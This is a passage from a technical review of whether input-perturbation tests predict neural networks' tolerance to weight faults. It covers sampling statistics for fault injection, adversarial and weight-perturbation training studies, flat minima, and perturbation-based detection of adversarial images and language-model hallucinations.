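N is the number of possible faults, e is the acceptable error in the measured failure rate, and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The constant t depends on the confidence level and is about 2.58 for 99%. A tester who cannot estimate p can set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

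ResNet-20 has 17,174,144 possible faults if any bit of any weight can be stuck at 0 or 1. Keeping the error to at most 1 percentage point at 99% confidence requires injecting 16,625 of them. MobileNetV2 has about eight times as many possible faults but requires only 14 more injections. For large networks, the number of injections depends almost entirely on the precision the tester wants.

A tester who expects about 5% of the faults to cause failures can set p to 0.05, which reduces the sample for ResNet-20 to about 3,160. If the true rate is higher, the error will be larger than planned.

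Ruospo and colleagues warn that such a sample describes only the network as a whole. The formula treats every fault as equally likely to cause a failure, but that likelihood varies across layers and bit positions. Of the 16,625 faults sampled in ResNet-20, only 27 fall in the first layer, so the estimate of that layer's failure rate has an error of about 25 percentage points in the worst case. To compare layers and bits, they apply the formula separately to each bit position in each layer, which raises the sample to 4,885,760 faults, more than a quarter of all possible faults.

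They then reduce this number by estimating p for each bit position from the average change a flip there makes to the network's weights. A flip in the last fraction bit almost never matters, so a few injections are enough to confirm it. This cuts the total to 207,837, or 1.2% of the possible faults. As a check, they also injected every possible fault into both networks, which took about 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 for MobileNetV2. They report that the exhaustive results confirmed those from the samples.

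Bires and colleagues similarly checked their sampling by activation value. In ResNet8, the average errors from this sampling stayed within their target of 1 percentage point. Its savings over earlier methods grew with model size, at least within one family of image classifiers.

These formulas give the precision of one failure rate. If the failure rates from the input test and the fault test each have a margin of error of 1 percentage point, the difference between the rates has a margin of about 1.4 points. A tester planning an equivalence test should therefore calculate the sample size for the difference.

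### When more runs add little information

The interval for 8,000 runs assumed that the runs were independent, with a new fault and a new image each time. But testers usually inject one weight fault, run many images through the damaged network, and then move on to the next fault. A severe fault makes most of these images fail, so running 100 images with the same fault provides less information about faults in general than running 100 images with 100 different faults.

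If every fault has m images, the effective number of runs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

where c measures how similar the results for the same fault are, from 0 (no more alike than any other results) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 8,000 runs consist of 80 faults with 100 images each, and c is 0.05. The effective number is then about 1,340. If the input test has the same structure, for instance 80 fixed noise patterns with 100 images each, the 90% interval for the difference widens from between 0.6 and 2.4 points to between −0.6 and 3.6. The claim of equivalence is gone, although not a single result has changed.

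The software study has the same structure on a larger scale. Interface errors occurred in 31.8% of Natella and colleagues' experiments. Treating all 10,287 faults as independent would give this figure a 95% interval of less than ±1 percentage point. But the rate was 12.8% in one program and 71.5% in another, and three of the ten programs supplied more than three quarters of the faults. The narrow interval would therefore apply only to this mixture of programs and could not be used to predict the rate in another program.

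For networks, images are grouped within faults, and faults within trained models. Models may also share an architecture or a training set. Testing a claim about one deployed model requires many faults in that model, while testing a claim about a type of model requires many models, and injecting more faults into the same model is no substitute. For example, the accuracy of Dangarikar and Merkel's digit classifiers had a standard deviation of 31 points across five training runs, so their average accuracy has a standard error of about 14 points, however many images are tested.

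One practical remedy is to resample the data in their original groups. The tester draws models at random, with replacement, from those tested, then draws faults at random within each model and calculates the difference between the two tests. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences gives a confidence interval. With only three or four models, the interval is unreliable, so it's better to report each model's result separately.

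### Comparing rare, severe failures

Two tests can have similar failure rates and still differ in how often they cause severe failures, such as the collapses of OPT-125M under random bit flips. The tester therefore has to count severe failures separately, using the same threshold in both tests.

Rare failures require far more trials. A tester who sees no severe failure in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Comparing two rare rates is harder, because the precision depends on the number of failures. If two tests each produce ten severe failures in the same number of trials, the 90% interval for the ratio of their failure rates runs from about 0.5 to 2. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even this rough comparison takes about 10,000 trials per test.

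The single worst result is a poor basis for comparison because it tends to get worse as the number of trials grows. Faults tested in 10,000 trials will usually look more dangerous than noise tested in 100, even if the underlying risks are the same.

A tester can save trials by favoring the faults most likely to do harm. According to *ISimDL* (2023), random selection can reach every fault but wastes most injections on harmless ones. With the best existing selective methods, around 80% of the chosen faults cause errors, but these methods cover only about a fifth of the possible faults. With the paper's own method, the share of faults that cause errors reaches up to 60% within the first 100, and the method can go on to cover the rest.

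The results of such a test need correcting before they can serve as failure rates. Suppose the top exponent bit makes up one sixteenth of a model's weight bits, and 20% of flips there cause a severe failure, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. If half the injected flips hit the top exponent bit, about 10% of the trials fail severely, but the true rate for a random flip is 20% × 1/16 + 0.1% × 15/16, or about 1.3%. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) gives methods for calculating confidence limits when a tester divides the faults into groups like this and samples each group separately.

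Input perturbations rarely allow the same shortcut, because nobody can list all the possible noise patterns and divide them into groups. A tester can instead use an adversarial attack to search for a damaging pattern. The attack produces a worst case rather than a failure rate, so the fair comparison is with bit flips chosen by an attacker. An attack on the input will nearly always seem harsher than random flips, even if a few well-chosen flips would destroy the network.

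## What comparisons in image classifiers have found

Only a few researchers have disturbed both the inputs and the weights of the same image classifiers. Most of them train a network to resist one kind of disturbance and test whether it also resists the other. Training on adversarial images doesn't seem to make a network more resistant to disturbed weights, and may make it less so. Training with small changes to the weights does help a network resist adversarial images, but the main reason may have little to do with faults.

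### Training on attacked images

In an early comparison, Tsai and colleagues trained classifiers with four fully connected layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They attacked pixels and weights together in 100 small steps, each in the direction that increased the network's error. A step changed a weight by 0.0005, so no weight could move by more than 0.05 in total. The attack therefore resembles a slight, coordinated drift of all the weights rather than a flipped exponent bit.

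One study measured accuracy under many combinations of input attack strength and weight attack strength, and gave each network an area score, which is higher if accuracy holds up under stronger attacks. Compared with a standard network, a network trained on attacked images did worse under weight changes, and a network trained against weight changes did only slightly better on altered images.

Training against both weight and input changes gave much higher scores. Tsai and colleagues trained their best network with adversarial training and a penalty on the weight term of their error bound. It scored about 24% higher than adversarial training alone. If the score is proportional to average accuracy, this is like a rise from 50% to 62%. A single score doesn't show how much of the gain came under each kind of change.

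The adversarially trained networks were also trained with different optimiser settings from the standard network, which may account for some of the difference in weight robustness. The "weight" network was trained with a small penalty for sensitivity to input changes of up to 0.01, which could explain its slight advantage on altered images.

Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, had already reported a similar result for stuck-at-zero faults. They trained one network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against consistent answers on attacked ones, and another with Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network's response smooth. When they raised the share of faulty parameters from 50% to 90%, the TRADES network lost 26.93 percentage points of accuracy and the Tikhonov network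 lost 1.14.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the penalty may itself have protected the second network. Isolating that effect would require comparing the adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. The accuracy losses also leave out any damage from the first 50% of faults, so a network that had already failed by that point could show only a small loss.

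Duddu and colleagues judge fault tolerance mainly by the gap between a network's accuracy on its training images and its accuracy on new ones, rather than by injecting faults. They reason that a network with a small gap spreads its computation evenly across units, so losing a few does little harm. The table gives this gap in percentage points for convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights across the whole image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing.

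| Training | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.26 | 8.01 |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 6.95 | 4.90 |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 17.22 | 8.86 |

On FashionMNIST, the adversarially trained network's gap is less than one point larger than the ordinary network's. More importantly, the gap depends only on a network's answers, so the plain and duplicated networks described earlier have the same gap, although losing a hidden unit harms them differently. A network that guessed at random would have a gap of about zero and would count as highly fault-tolerant.

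Duddu and colleagues also report that, on CIFAR-10, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.125 in the adversarially trained network and 0.032 in the regularised one. But rescaling a hidden unit can change this standard deviation without changing what happens when the unit fails.

### The 2026 experiment with stuck weights

Dangarikar and Merkel reached the same conclusion in August 2026. They don't cite Duddu and colleagues and, unlike them, compared adversarial with ordinary training in a fault test. Their network had three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer with ten outputs. They trained it on MNIST for 10 epochs (passes through the training images). For the adversarially trained version, they added 5 epochs on a mixture of ordinary images and attacked ones, whose pixels could each change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

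They then set weights to zero in steps of 10%, up to 80%, and measured accuracy after each step. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner, and the two curves diverged clearly after 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel also tested pruned versions of the adversarially trained network, made by removing the weights closest to zero and retraining the rest. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images in percent, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

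| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% faults | 80% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35 ± 0.16 | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 11.80 ± 0.39 |
| 20% | 98.35 ± 0.12 | 80.89 ± 13.83 | 12.20 ± 1.64 |
| 40% | 98.32 ± 0.15 | 93.60 ± 1.36 | 12.81 ± 2.01 |
| 60% | 98.39 ± 0.18 | 89.10 ± 7.02 | 11.42 ± 0.13 |
| 80% | 98.33 ± 0.19 | 72.36 ± 16.96 | 12.54 ± 2.11 |

The mean of 70.41% may not be close to any of the five results. For example, four networks at 84% and one at 15% would have nearly the same mean and standard deviation. With five runs and this much variation, a rough 95% confidence interval for the mean extends from about 32% to beyond 100%, so even a normally trained network that lost no accuracy at 40% faults would not differ significantly from the adversarially trained one at that fault rate. The 23-point advantage of 40% pruning over no pruning isn't significant either (p is about 0.17).

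Another problem is that the adversarially trained networks trained for 5 more epochs than the ordinary ones, an increase of 50%. Training the ordinary networks for 5 more epochs on unaltered images would have shown whether longer training alone makes a network more fragile. The pruned networks trained for even longer and did no worse on average, which is slight evidence against that explanation. But retraining after pruning may also have adapted them to working with fewer weights.

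A network's decision boundary separates the images it assigns to different classes. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training pushes this boundary away from the training images, so that small pixel changes can't move an image across it, and that stuck weights then push it back. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for their main result. A boundary that starts further away should take more faults to reach an unaltered image, unless the same faults also move it further.

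The idea explains why faults might weaken a network's resistance to attacks. If they do, accuracy should fall more on attacked images than on ordinary ones. At 40% faults, the unpruned network's accuracy fell 31 points under projected gradient descent and 28 points on ordinary images, a difference too small to be meaningful given the variation between runs. A direct test would measure the distance from each image to the decision boundary in both kinds of network after every fault step.

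Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to decide how many weights to set to zero at each step. The paper describes each step as setting 10% of the remaining active weights to zero, which could mean 10% of the original weights or 10% of those still active. After four steps, 40% of the weights would be zero under the first reading and about 34% under the second.

All three studies suggest that adversarial training makes weights more fragile. They used different networks and different kinds of weight change, so their agreement is less likely to be a coincidence. However, all the networks were small, two of the studies used only MNIST, and none tested bit flips. The evidence is still strong enough to reject the assumption that a network trained on attacked images will also tolerate faults.

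### Training on random input noise

Random noise is milder than an attack, so training on it might have a different effect. Duddu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which a network tells apart points from two circles. When trained without noise, the network classified 75.7% of test points correctly. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.01 raised this to 77.1%, but accuracy fell to 67.1% at 0.1 and to 44.3% at 0.5. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank at the lowest noise level and grew at the higher ones, so they concluded that a little noise improves fault tolerance and more noise reduces it.

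All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 70 points. If the test set was that size, the improvement is one more correct answer. The conclusion about faults also depends entirely on the gap.

Theory suggests that training on input noise gives only limited protection against internal faults. In the two-layer networks for which Braun and colleagues derived their formula, this training penalises only the product of the two weight matrices. The plain, rescaled and duplicated networks all have the same product, so the training does not favour any of them. It can shrink the product, which reduces the effect of some faults, but it does not balance the layers or create spare units.

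### Training with altered weights

Researchers first perturbed weights during adversarial training to solve a problem called robust overfitting. After a certain point, an adversarially trained network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a mid-sized image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, after which it correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images.

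Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, adds a second attack to each training step:

1. Alter every image in the current batch to increase the network's error.
2. Shift the weights to increase the average error on the whole batch. The shift in each layer can't exceed a small share of the layer's size (the square root of its sum of squared weights), for example 0.5%.
3. Calculate the training update at the shifted weights.
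4. Undo the shift and apply the update to the original weights.

Each image gets its own alteration, but all the images in a batch share one weight shift, just as a damaged weight would affect them all. The additional steps lengthen training by about 8%. They raised the network's best accuracy on attacked test images from 52.79% to 55.39%, and Wu and colleagues also found improvements on two other image sets. A larger network's accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04% under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks.

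Random weight shifts of up to 30% of the weights' size barely improved accuracy on attacked images, even though 30% is 60 times the size that worked for chosen shifts. Random shifts of 60% or more reduced accuracy. This difference is plausible because a random shift seldom points in a harmful direction. In a layer with 10,000 weights, it typically moves the weights only a hundredth as far in the most harmful direction as a chosen shift of the same length.

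A benefit from one kind of weight perturbation may therefore not extend to another. The chosen shifts resemble a very weak attack on all the weights, whereas accidental faults are usually random and often affect only a few. The improvement on attacked images is therefore weak evidence of how networks respond to such faults.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, asked whether robustness to weight changes causes the improvement. They trained the same type of network with weight shifts from one eighth to eight times a standard size. Small shifts raised the best accuracy on attacked images somewhat, while large ones reduced it considerably. They argue that a network has limited capacity, and that defending against large weight changes leaves less of it for defending against attacks. They infer this from the drop in accuracy and don't measure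 capacity directly.

Yu and colleagues also shifted the weights using only some of the attacked images. Using images on which the network had a low error was enough to stop robust overfitting, while using images with a high error did not stop it and made the network less robust. They therefore proposed a method that uses only images whose error is below a threshold. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images.

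| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| With weight shifts based on all images | 55.5% | 54.6% |
| With weight shifts based on low-error images | 58.6% | 58.0% |

The shifts based on all images raise accuracy by 3.2 points at the best epoch and by 9.6 points at the last. Much of the benefit therefore comes from preventing the late decline. If weight robustness itself were responsible, stronger shifts should have kept helping, at least until they disrupted training. Yu and colleagues conclude that robustness to weight changes and robustness to attacks don't benefit each other. Their experiments don't fully support this conclusion because they varied the weight shifts used in training but didn't measure how well the finished networks tolerated faults.

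Results can differ even between two attacks on the input. In a larger network, the low-error method beat the original one by 4.3 points under projected gradient descent, but by only 0.8 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is also standard. A comparison of input and fault tests should therefore include more than one input test.

### Flat minima

A network sits in a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly raise its error. Flatness seems similar to fault tolerance, so a link between flatness and resistance to attacks would be encouraging for the use of input perturbations to test fault tolerance. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) compared many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different versions of adversarial training and found that the flatter ones generally had a lower error on attacked images.

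Their measure of average flatness is

E[L(w + ν)] − L(w)

where w is the list of weights, ν is a random change to them, and E is the average over such changes. L is not the ordinary error. It is the highest error that an attacker can cause by altering the image within fixed limits, and the attacker chooses a new alteration for each changed set of weights. If L is 1.2 with the original weights and averages 1.5 with changed ones, the result is 0.3, and lower values mean a flatter minimum.

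This measure compares the network's results on attacked images before and after a weight change, while a fault test makes the same comparison on unaltered images. Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness on unaltered images can't be expected to accompany resistance to attacks. The following made-up errors show how flatness on attacked images can differ from flatness on unaltered ones.

| | Network A | Network B |
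|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, original weights | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unaltered images, changed weights | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attacked images, original weights | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Attacked images, changed weights | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Network A does better than network B on attacked images. It is also flatter there, meaning that changing the weights raises its error less (by 0.2, compared with 0.8 for B). This fits the pattern that Stutz and colleagues found. But on unaltered images, the same weight changes raise A's error by 0.4 and B's by only 0.1, so B is more fault-tolerant.

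They limited their random changes to a share of each layer's size, up to 50%, so larger weights receive larger changes. This was meant to avoid the objection of Dinh and colleagues that rescaling a network can change its flatness without changing its outputs. The objection still applies to measures of curvature. One network's largest curvature was 1,990. It fell to 505 when they scaled the network up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled it down, although neither change affected its robustness.

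A relative limit ignores scale, so it suits percentage errors in an analogue chip but not faults of a fixed absolute size, such as bit flips in fixed-point weights.

The link was stronger for random weight changes than for the worst ones. In plots of the error, a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation looked particularly sharp in the worst directions, although its training was supposed to flatten them. Stutz and colleagues caution against judging flatness from plots. Still, a training method may not achieve what its name suggests, so a tester has to measure weight robustness after training.

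Training for flatness on unaltered images does help against weight noise. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained the mid-sized classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They added Gaussian noise to the weights during training, testing or both. The noise was proportional to the largest weight in each filter, as in some analogue chips, so simply rescaling the weights couldn't reduce its effect. The table gives accuracy on test images.

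| Noise level in training | No test noise | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.07 | 77.2% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

The best training noise was higher than the noise expected in use. Jacobson and colleagues support this with a bound on the error under weight noise. The bound is the sum of the training error under noise and a term that shrinks as the training noise grows, so raising the training noise can lower the bound.

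They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which briefly shifts the weights in the direction that raises the error before each update. It resembles adversarial weight perturbation but doesn't attack the images. It protected the network against weak weight noise better than training with any level of random noise did. It did poorly against strong noise, because training with large shifts left the network with gradients too small to learn from. So a network trained to keep its error steady under tiny weight changes may still fail under large ones, just as a network can resist slight input noise and fail under strong noise.

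### Training on the faults themselves

The most direct way to protect weights is to expose the network to the expected faults during training. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) did this for chips that run at low voltage to save energy. Below a certain voltage, memory cells begin to fail, and each fault flips a stored bit. The researchers trained networks with random bit flips in the weights and limited the weights to a narrow range, a method called weight clipping.

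On CIFAR-10, this allowed energy savings of about 20% with 8-bit weights, while accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points. It also helped against chosen flips, up to 320 of which pushed an unprotected network's error rate above 90%, no better than guessing. Training on chosen flips lowered that error rate to 26.22%, and training on random flips also gave surprisingly good protection.

Some earlier researchers recorded which memory cells fail in a particular chip and trained networks on that pattern. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues found that these networks did not cope with other voltages or other memory chips, whereas training on new random bit flips did carry over. Since protection did not always carry over between two patterns of bit flips in the same weights, there is little reason to expect it from training on altered pixels. Stutz and colleagues also had to inject flips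 into the activations and inputs separately to make networks tolerate errors there.

Weight clipping works by spreading the computation over more weights. Suppose all inputs to a unit are 1 and its output should be 1. One weight of 1 or ten weights of 0.1 can produce this output. An error in one stored weight can change the output by up to 2 if the weights range from −1 to 1, but by at most 0.2 if they range from −0.1 to 0.1.

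The storage format also affects tolerance to bit flips. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues found that the method of rounding weights to integers greatly affected this tolerance, even though it didn't affect accuracy without faults.

### Comparing many classifiers

None of these studies reports a correlation, across many models, between accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar damage and accuracy under injected faults. Such a correlation would show whether input tests and fault tests rank classifiers in the same order. Jacobson and colleagues point out that many researchers have studied corrupted inputs but few have studied random noise in weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele compare the most models, but they measure how weight changes affect performance on adversarial images.

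The training experiments suggest that any correlation would depend on which models the study includes. Some methods seem to help with both bit flips and attacked images. Weight clipping improves tolerance to bit flips, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that it also improves resistance to attacked images in adversarially trained networks. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, may also help with both. Galloway and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with weight decay lost accuracy more gradually as attacks grew stronger, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 90%, compared with 94% without weight decay.

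Adversarial training seems to push the two kinds of robustness apart. Suppose a tester trains four classifiers, with and without adversarial training and with and without weight clipping, and finds these losses in percentage points:

| Classifier | Loss under an input attack | Loss under weight faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 20 |
| Clipped | 34 | 8 |
| Adversarially trained | 12 | 32 |
| Adversarially trained and clipped | 9 | 15 |

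The input test correctly ranks the first two classifiers by fault tolerance, and also the last two. But across all four, the rank correlation is zero, because the input test ranks both adversarially trained classifiers above the clipped one, which tolerates faults best.

To separate these effects, a researcher could train several networks with each combination of methods, keeping the architecture, number format and length of training the same. They could then report the correlation within each group and across all groups.

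## Predicting which individual inputs will fail

An input perturbation test that ranks networks incorrectly by fault tolerance might still predict which inputs a damaged network will get wrong. This would help someone who already has a network and wants a person to check its least reliable answers. The inputs that fail under perturbation probably overlap somewhat with those that fail under internal faults, because a small disturbance of either kind can change an answer that scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

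### Margin divided by gradient

The gradient of the prediction margin lists how fast the margin changes with each input value or each weight. Its norm is the fastest rate at which the margin can fall. To a first approximation, a change of size s lowers a margin m by at most s‖g‖, where g is the gradient, so the answer can flip once

s > m / ‖g‖

An input test and a weight fault share the same m but have different gradients. The table compares two inputs to one network.

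| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient norm for inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient norm for weights | 5 | 40 |
| Input change that flips the answer | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Weight change that flips the answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Input A fails first under input changes, but input B fails first under weight changes, even though B's margin is four times A's. B's weight gradient might be so large because B produces strong activations.

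These thresholds apply to a change in the most harmful direction. A random change spread over n numbers typically moves the margin by only s‖g‖/√n. Since n is the same for every input, this raises all the thresholds in a test by the same factor and doesn't change the order of the inputs.

The two orders agree more closely when the margins vary more relative to the gradient norms. If the margin and the two gradient norms vary independently across inputs, and their logarithms have equal variance, the logarithms of the two thresholds have a correlation of 0.5. If the margin's logarithm has four times the variance of each gradient norm's logarithm, the correlation is 0.8.

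Input and weight perturbation tests can agree on which inputs are fragile even if they disagree on which models are. Suppose classifiers P and Q have the same margins and input gradients on every image, but Q's weight gradients are ten times as large. An input test gives the same result for both, although Q tolerates only a tenth of the weight error. The images still fail in the same order in both classifiers, because the factor of ten applies to every image.

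### Why large bit flips break the rule

The gradient describes very small changes, so the approximation can be wrong even for a moderate fault. In the parts classifier, the sound part measuring (4, 1) leaves h2 at zero. The gradient for the weight from x1 to h2 is therefore zero, so the approximation predicts that no fault in that weight will affect the margin. But changing the weight from −1 to 0 lowers the margin from 7 to 3.

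Very large flips also make the margin less relevant. If B's gradient norm of 40 comes equally from a million weights, each weight has a slope of 0.04. A flip that turns a weight of 0.02 into 1,311 would then move the margin by about 52 on the straight-line estimate. The estimate is unreliable at that size, but it shows that a margin of 2 protects little more than one of 0.5. The outcome depends more on whether the input activates the faulty weight at all, and on which label the error pushes the output towards.

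### Damaging the network to find suspicious images

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, used weight changes to detect adversarial images. They made slightly damaged copies of a classifier, called mutants, and counted how often each image's label changed. They damaged each copy by replacing some weights with random numbers, shuffling a neuron's weights, swapping neurons within a layer, or multiplying a neuron's weights by −1. They generated 500 mutants for each kind and strength of damage, and kept only those with at least 90% of the original accuracy.

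One experiment used mutants of an MNIST classifier, which were copies with the sign of the weights reversed for about 12 of the 236 neurons. On average, an image that the original network classified correctly got a different label in 3.9% of the mutants, compared with 32.5% for an image it misclassified. With about 40 of 7,914 neurons reversed in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the averages were 5.1% and 32.2%. For images from five adversarial attacks, the averages ranged from 22% to 59%.

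The proposed explanation is that an attack stops just after pushing an image across a decision boundary, leaving a small margin. The results only partly fit this. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, while the fast gradient sign method takes a step of fixed size and may go well past the boundary. Carlini-Wagner images should therefore have been more fragile on MNIST, but they changed label in 27.7% of mutants, compared with 54.5% for fast gradient sign images. Differences in the weight gradients may be part of the reason.

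The study also allows a direct comparison with an input test. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), proposed altering the image at random and counting label changes. The table gives the AUROC of both methods, with mutants made by reversing neurons. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial or misclassified image has a higher label-change rate than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

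| Images to detect | MNIST, altered image | MNIST, altered network | CIFAR-10, altered image | CIFAR-10, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Saliency map attack | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Attack without access to the network | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

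The two methods did equally well on unattacked images. We would expect this from a shared margin, although equal scores don't show that both methods flag the same images.

False alarms limit the method. Wang and colleagues tested mutants one at a time until the evidence was strong enough to decide whether an image was adversarial. On CIFAR-10, this took about 86 mutants with reversed neurons per image. The detector caught 90.6% of the adversarial images but also flagged 26% of the correctly classified ones. If 10 in 1,000 images were adversarial, it would catch 9 of them and raise about 257 false alarms.

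### Unstable answers from language models

Researchers have applied the same idea to hallucinations, the fluent but wrong answers that language models sometimes give. Liu and colleagues add their noise to MLP activations in roughly the top third of a model's layers. They generate ten answers to each question, with new noise for each answer, and calculate the answer entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the ten answers that agree on a particular result. Ten identical answers give 0, and a split of seven to three gives about 0.61. A high value counts as a warning that the most common answer is wrong.

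The baseline is the same procedure without noise, so answers vary only because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Adding noise raised the AUROC for all six models on all three question sets. The gain was up to 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at most 0.02 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

Liu and colleagues also perturbed the input of one model, Llama-3.2-3B, by shuffling the worked examples in the prompt. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

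| Disturbance | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens only | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.774 |
| With shuffled examples | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.783 |
| With internal noise | 0.827 | 0.728 | 0.785 |
| With both | 0.828 | 0.730 | 0.792 |

Internal noise had an advantage because its strength was tuned separately for each question set, while shuffling has no strength to tune. With a single relative strength for all three sets, internal noise scored 0.799, 0.719 and 0.784, which was still clearly better than shuffling on GSM8K but no better on the other two.

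Liu and colleagues also report that, for Llama-2-7B, the entropy caused by internal noise alone and the entropy caused by random token choice alone have a correlation of 0.58 across GSM8K questions. So questions with unstable answers under internal noise also tend to have unstable answers under random token choice. But random token choice doesn't alter the prompt, so this correlation isn't evidence about tests that perturb the input.

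Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, add random noise to the weights of the attention layers instead of to activations, then compare the next-token probabilities from several noisy copies of the model. Their score measures disagreement between copies separately from ordinary uncertainty. For two tokens, the score is zero if every copy gives each token a probability of 50%, and highest if half the copies give one token 100% and the other half give the other token 100%. They report that this score detects wrong solutions better than the baselines on three sets of mathematics problems. Their analysis assumes fresh noise at every token, so it doesn't represent a lasting weight fault.

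### Gradients instead of noise

The gradient gives much the same information as small random noise. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, show that if every weight has a small independent error with variance σ², the variance of an answer's probability is approximately σ²‖g‖², where g is now the gradient of that probability. Estimating this variance therefore takes one forward and one backward pass through the model instead of many noisy runs.

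This gradient already depends on the margin. For a choice between two answers, it equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin, where p is the probability of the chosen answer. If the margins of inputs A and B are differences in log-probability, p is 0.62 for A and 0.88 for B. The gradient norms for weights are then about 1.2 for A and 4.2 for B, so B is correctly predicted to be more fragile.

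The method had mixed results at detecting wrong answers. Combined with a measure of ordinary uncertainty, it achieved the best average AUROC on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but only 0.63. On TriviaQA, the gradient norm did little better than chance. An answer's sensitivity to the weights does not determine whether it is correct. *Grad Detect* (2026) uses each layer's gradients separately and reports an improvement of 3 to 8 percentage points over detectors based on the model's confidence.

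Liew and colleagues multiply the length of the original weight gradient by a measure of how far their embedding noise turns its direction. Across 100 answers from Llama-3-8B, half of them confidently wrong, this score correlated at 0.855 with the largest curvature of the model's error. This is the most direct evidence here that an input perturbation can locate answers that are sensitive to small weight changes. But computing the score requires access to the model's gradients, and someone with that access could usually inject faults instead.

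Liew and colleagues also compared embedding noise with dropout, which sets random activations to zero and so resembles a set of stuck-at faults. The AUROCs differed by less than 0.01 in all six cases, for example 0.813 and 0.803 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. They treat this as proof that both disturbances recover the same signal, which is doubtful for two reasons. In all six cases, the scores for embedding noise are identical to four decimal places to those for adding "Please answer this:" to the prompt, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. The default noise was also 8 to 47 times as large as the embeddings themselves, so an approximation that holds only for small changes can't explain the result.

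### How far to trust the scores

Testing a detector requires labels for which answers are wrong, and these labels contain errors. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that if a share q of the labels is flipped at random, a true AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2q) + q. With 10% of labels wrong, 0.90 becomes 0.82 and 0.75 becomes 0.70, so the gap between two detectors also shrinks. Errors that aren't random can change which detector looks best. Liew and colleagues' method came first in all 12 combinations of model and question set when they labelled answers by similarity of meaning, but in only 6 when they labelled them by shared words.

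Input-only detectors vary in what they disturb. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) removes influential keywords from a question and trains a classifier on the model's reactions. The classifier's main weak case was GSM8K, where its AUROC was about 0.74 to 0.76. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds very weak noise to the embeddings to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning.

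Correct answers can be more sensitive to perturbation than wrong ones. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) asks a model whether its own answer is true, with and without distracting text in the prompt. Some distracting texts change the model's confidence more for true answers than for hallucinated ones. The suggested reason is that the distraction can hide the evidence in the prompt that a true answer rests on, whereas a hallucinated answer has no such evidence. With these texts, a tester who treated every unstable answer as doubtful would tend to flag true answers rather than hallucinated ones.

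### Wrong answers and answers that a fault will break

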